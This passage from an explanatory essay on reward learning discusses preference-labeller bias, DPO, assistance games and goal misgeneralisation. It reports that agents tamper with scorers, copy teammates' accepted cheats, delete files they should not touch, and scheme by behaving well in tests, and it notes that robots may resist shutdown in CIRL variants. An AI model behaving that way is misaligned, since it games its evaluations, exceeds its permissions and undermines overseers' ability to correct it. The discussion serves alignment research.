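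Another theorem uses differences between labellers to deal with spurious features that nobody has named. Suppose one labeller is swayed by length and accuracy, and another by a confident tone and accuracy. Only accuracy influences both, so the program keeps it. The theorem assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of features, that every labeller responds to all the real features, and that no spurious feature influences everyone.

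The last condition is the hardest to meet. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature all the labellers respond to would look just like a real one. If every labeller likes to be agreed with, the designer cannot tell from their choices whether agreement is a bias or something they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof led to the same difficulty, and in both cases the designer has to add an assumption that cannot be derived from the data.

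### Cheating by current agents

Agents still exploit the measures that people use to judge their work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

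| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates show that frequent cheating is avoidable, but they don't show which training signal causes or prevents it, because developers combine human preferences, automatic tests, AI judges and rubrics, and the tracker measures only the finished model. A high rate might come from a flawed reward model, tests that accepted bad programs, or an agent that learned a goal different from its reward.

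The situation also affects how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70 per cent of the time on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

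The counts also depend on what the examiners notice. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the counts as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases.

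## What a separate reward function adds

Leike and colleagues argue for keeping the reward function separate from the policy. They expect this to reduce the amount of feedback needed, show where a failure comes from, let designers plug in better agents, and help agents do better than people can demonstrate. A designer might still prefer to train the policy directly on people's feedback, as COACH and Advise do, because the agent then has no learned reward function to exploit.

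### Testing the case for separation

The argument that a separate reward function saves human feedback assumes that training a policy directly requires people to judge every interaction. That would be impractical when an agent can take weeks of play to learn an Atari game. A reward model avoids this work, but newer methods also train a policy directly from a limited set of comparisons.

Having a separate reward function helps to diagnose failures. Suppose a trained delivery robot keeps crossing the rug. A programmer can have the reward model score both the crossing and the detour. If the crossing scores higher, the reward model is wrong and needs more comparisons. If the detour scores higher, the robot has failed to learn. Reading the whole reward function is much harder than comparing two scores. A single weight such as *w* = 4 is easy to understand, but few people could make sense of a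 neural network with billions of parameters. Potential shaping can also make a good reward function look absurd.

Training a new agent with a frozen reward model has tended to work poorly, as Ibarz and colleagues found, so people have to keep labelling. But Leike and colleagues cite work by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues in which further training could sometimes rescue a policy that had stopped working in new surroundings, provided that the reward model still worked.

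A separate reward function might let an agent exceed human performance through search. A chess program that only imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. To invent new strategies, it has to try moves nobody showed it and have something score the results. Leike and colleagues add that demonstrations and judgements of value or advantage require a user who already knows roughly how to do the task, which usually keeps the agent from becoming much better than people.

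Deep TAMER is a partial counterexample, because most of its agents beat their own trainers at Bowling without a reward function whose values could be summed. In that game, the advantage came from having trainers judge results instead of demonstrating throws, and a designer can do that without a separate reward function.

### Fitting the policy to comparisons

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The method starts from the usual goal of maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the best policy under that penalty is

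π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, λ is the weight of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] + λ log *Z*(*x*)

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Writing *h*(*y*) for the first term on the right,

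P(*A* ≻ *B*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)))]

Training adjusts the policy directly until this formula fits people's choices. The reward is implicit in how much more likely each response has become.

Suppose the robot's initial policy picks the detour and the crossing with equal probability, and λ is 0.5. The owner prefers the detour 88 per cent of the time, so the detour's return is higher by 2. DPO raises the detour's probability to 98.2 per cent, because 0.5 × log(0.982/0.018) = 2. A perfectly fitted reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning would produce the same policy.

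Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues also proposed in 2023, extends the idea to tasks with many steps. It assumes that people judge by regret, so each choice reflects the advantages of the actions in the two clips. If the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals α log π(*a* | *s*), where α is the size of the bonus. A program can therefore replace the return of each clip in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of these terms. With α = 1, a policy that takes the detour 88 per cent of the time gives the two routes advantages of −0.13 and −2.13, which again differ by 2.

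Knox and colleagues used a related method when they had agents act directly on learned advantages. They point out that using the advantages as a reward for further training wastes computation, because the advantages already identify the best action.

These methods remove a stage of training but make the same assumptions about people. If the owner favours clips that end near the door, DPO learns that bias just as a reward model would. Direct methods can also overoptimise, as described in the previous section.

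Studies comparing DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model have reached different results. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning on summaries and short dialogues, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In 2024 Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a reward model did slightly better, by up to 2.5 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in general tasks. Better preference data made more difference than the choice of method.

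*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two kinds of reward using the same data, loss and language model. The hidden reward relied more on the particular words in a response, so it often ranked responses less accurately when the wording changed. Gokul Swamy and colleagues (2025) suggest that the extra stage might help because, in many tasks, a good reward function is simpler than a good policy and so takes fewer comparisons to learn. The delivery robot is an extreme case, since its reward depends on one unknown number while its policy needs a move for every position in every room.

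If the owner fits the policy directly, the resulting move probabilities or advantages may be useless once the rug moves. A chatbot that answers one prompt at a time has less to plan, so this simpler method is easier to justify there.

### Acting before the reward is known

An agent may do better if it learns the reward and acts on it at the same time, which also challenges separation. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot begins with a range of possible reward functions, revises their probabilities as it watches the person, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

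The person has a reason to teach. When a robot is watching, an owner crossing the room might walk much farther around the rug than necessary instead of taking the quickest acceptable route, because teaching the robot to avoid the rug will save trouble later.

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that assistance has several benefits over learning a reward first. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the main benefit using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and finish the pie.

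To see what this plan gains, suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings, and the right pie is worth 9 to her and a wrong one nothing. She will be home in two hours. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and each hour she waits after getting home subtracts 2 from the pie's value.

| Plan | Expected value of the pie | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
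| Guess the filling and bake now | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Do nothing until Alice answers | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Make the crust, then ask | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Let *R*(*a*, θ) be the value of filling *a* when Alice's true reward is θ. A robot that has to guess does best by choosing the filling with the highest average value, which earns max E[*R*(*a*, θ)] = 3. If it knows the answer, it can pick the best filling each time and earn an average of E[max *R*(*a*, θ)] = 9. An answer is therefore worth at most 6.

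A system with separate modules misses the best plan. Its learning module passes on a set of probabilities, and its planning module maximises expected reward as if it will learn nothing more. The system therefore guesses or, if the designer makes it finish learning first, stands idle until Alice gets home. TalkRL also covers a compromise in which the system alternates between, say, ten steps of learning and ten of acting. Shah says this doesn't work either. The planner still doesn't take the next round of learning into account, so it has no reason to leave the pie unfilled.

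With assistance, the robot also asks only useful questions. A robot built only to learn a complete reward function might ask Alice where she would like to hide if Martians landed. Her answer is part of her reward function, but a robot that plans ahead can tell that it will probably never need to know. The robot can also learn while it helps. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas a standard system would watch the whole task and help next time.

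The two approaches are equivalent when the robot acts only after all the communication is finished. Shah also distinguishes how a system is trained from how it behaves. Developers could use human feedback to train a chatbot that asks sensible questions and waits for answers, so assistance does not have to replace the framework as a training method.

A system can get some of the benefit without a full assistance game. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants that are unsure of a person's goal. One picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues it. The other chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all possible goals. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would make another goal impossible, the second assistant keeps both achievable. An ordinary planner can do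 the same if the reward model gives it a range of possible rewards instead of one estimate.

### What assistance costs

Solving an assistance game exactly takes an enormous amount of computation because the robot has to consider how the person would act under every possible reward function. With 4 human actions and 20 possible reward functions, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, rules the person might follow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by using the fact that the person knows the reward. For any given robot plan, a program can find the person's best action separately for each reward function, which leaves 80 combinations to check. Tracking the probabilities still takes a lot of computation when there are many possible rewards.

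*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for much larger problems. It combines a neural network that predicts the user's actions and rewards with a search through possible futures. Its assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and in a study with human players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The paper argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant earns reward for meeting the user's real goal, not for getting a good rating. That holds in training because the program can check whether the assistant has met a simulated user's goal, but nobody has such a check for a real user's poem or business plan.

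Progress on the theory depends on a similar assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In each round the person sees their own current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. For example, Alice might put out a red bowl when she wants cherry, and the robot would learn what the bowl means. The measure of success is how far the pair fall short of the best code they could have used. But the assistant observes the true reward after each round, and that reward is unavailable in reward learning. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when the setting is adaptive.

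The robot asks only when it is unsure enough about what Alice wants. If it believed with probability 0.9 that she wanted cherry, guessing would have an expected value of 8.1, compared with 7 for asking first, so it would not ask. This is sensible if the probability is right. But a robot with a wrong human model might reach 0.9 just because Alice once bought cherries, and it would then stop asking for the information that could correct it.

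The same problem arises when we hope that an uncertain robot will let people switch it off because it treats their command as evidence about the reward. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a version of this game in which the owner can't force a shutdown and the robot can act before or after asking. The robot may follow any plan that depends on the owner's answer, so it will obey only if obeying earns more expected reward than the other plans.

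### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A designer also has to get the trained agent to reason as intended. Deep learning searches for a network that scores well, and that network may neither track its uncertainty nor pursue the reward. Premise 7 can therefore fail even when all the earlier premises hold.

Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the reward model has *w* = 4, but the robot never tries the detour and always crosses the rug. An observer who assumes the robot is choosing well would infer a *w* below 1. The definition is inexact because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

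Rare rewards, badly scaled rewards and stalled training can all cause such a gap. Even an agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence may never find the best policy if it explores too little. Leike and colleagues suggest that designers may have to adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering the agent away from dangerous states. The most useful reward for training might then differ from an accurate description of what the person wants.

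Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the more basic objection that in many reinforcement learning algorithms, reward only controls how training changes the policy. In COACH's rule, for example, the trainer's press multiplies the adjustment that makes an action more or less likely. A high reward for the detour strengthens whatever led the robot to take it, which might be a tendency to avoid rugs or to follow the wall. The rule does not require the robot to represent the reward, let alone seek it.

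The objection is weaker for a system that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, because such a system does optimise reward. A trained network might also come to seek reward. *Returning to ARC* (2026) considers it quite possible that training will produce models that seek reward, or models that scheme by behaving well so that they can pursue other goals later. It argues that training on behaviour cannot penalise either tendency, and that developers have only crude tools for controlling how models generalise.

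Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. The reward was for reaching the coin, so during training, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

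The delivery robot could make a similar mistake if every rug in its training houses were red. A policy that avoids rugs and one that avoids red floors would earn the same return in those houses. In a house with a grey rug and red tiles, the second policy would cross the rug to keep off the tiles, although the reward model correctly penalised rugs throughout.

### How training carries over

Evidence from current language models is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report encouraging results with AI agents that designed training methods to correct ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who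 had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test.

How developers train a model can matter as much as its score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits, so a good score on familiar cases did not show what the model had learned. Another study on the blog found that a model generalised better from later alignment training if it was first taught the content of its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave.

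Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less favourable account from inside Anthropic, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell what a model is pursuing from what it writes, and reading its reward function would not settle the question either.

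These studies show that behaviour can fail to carry over from training, though none of them isolates a correct learned reward and tests the policy trained on it, as the CoinRun experiment did with the game's reward. Someone who understands the reward function therefore knows at most what the training rewarded, which undermines the claim by Leike and colleagues that this person knows what the agent is optimising for.

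The framework can still hold after this correction, because a reward function is also useful for checking an agent. If the robot enters the house with red tiles and crosses the grey rug, an accurate reward model gives the trip a low score. The owner can use that score to notice the mistake and train the robot further, without anyone having to label the new trips. This works only if the reward model generalizes to the new house better than the policy did. The mistake must also appear in a test before it does any harm, but a model that schemes would behave well in the test.
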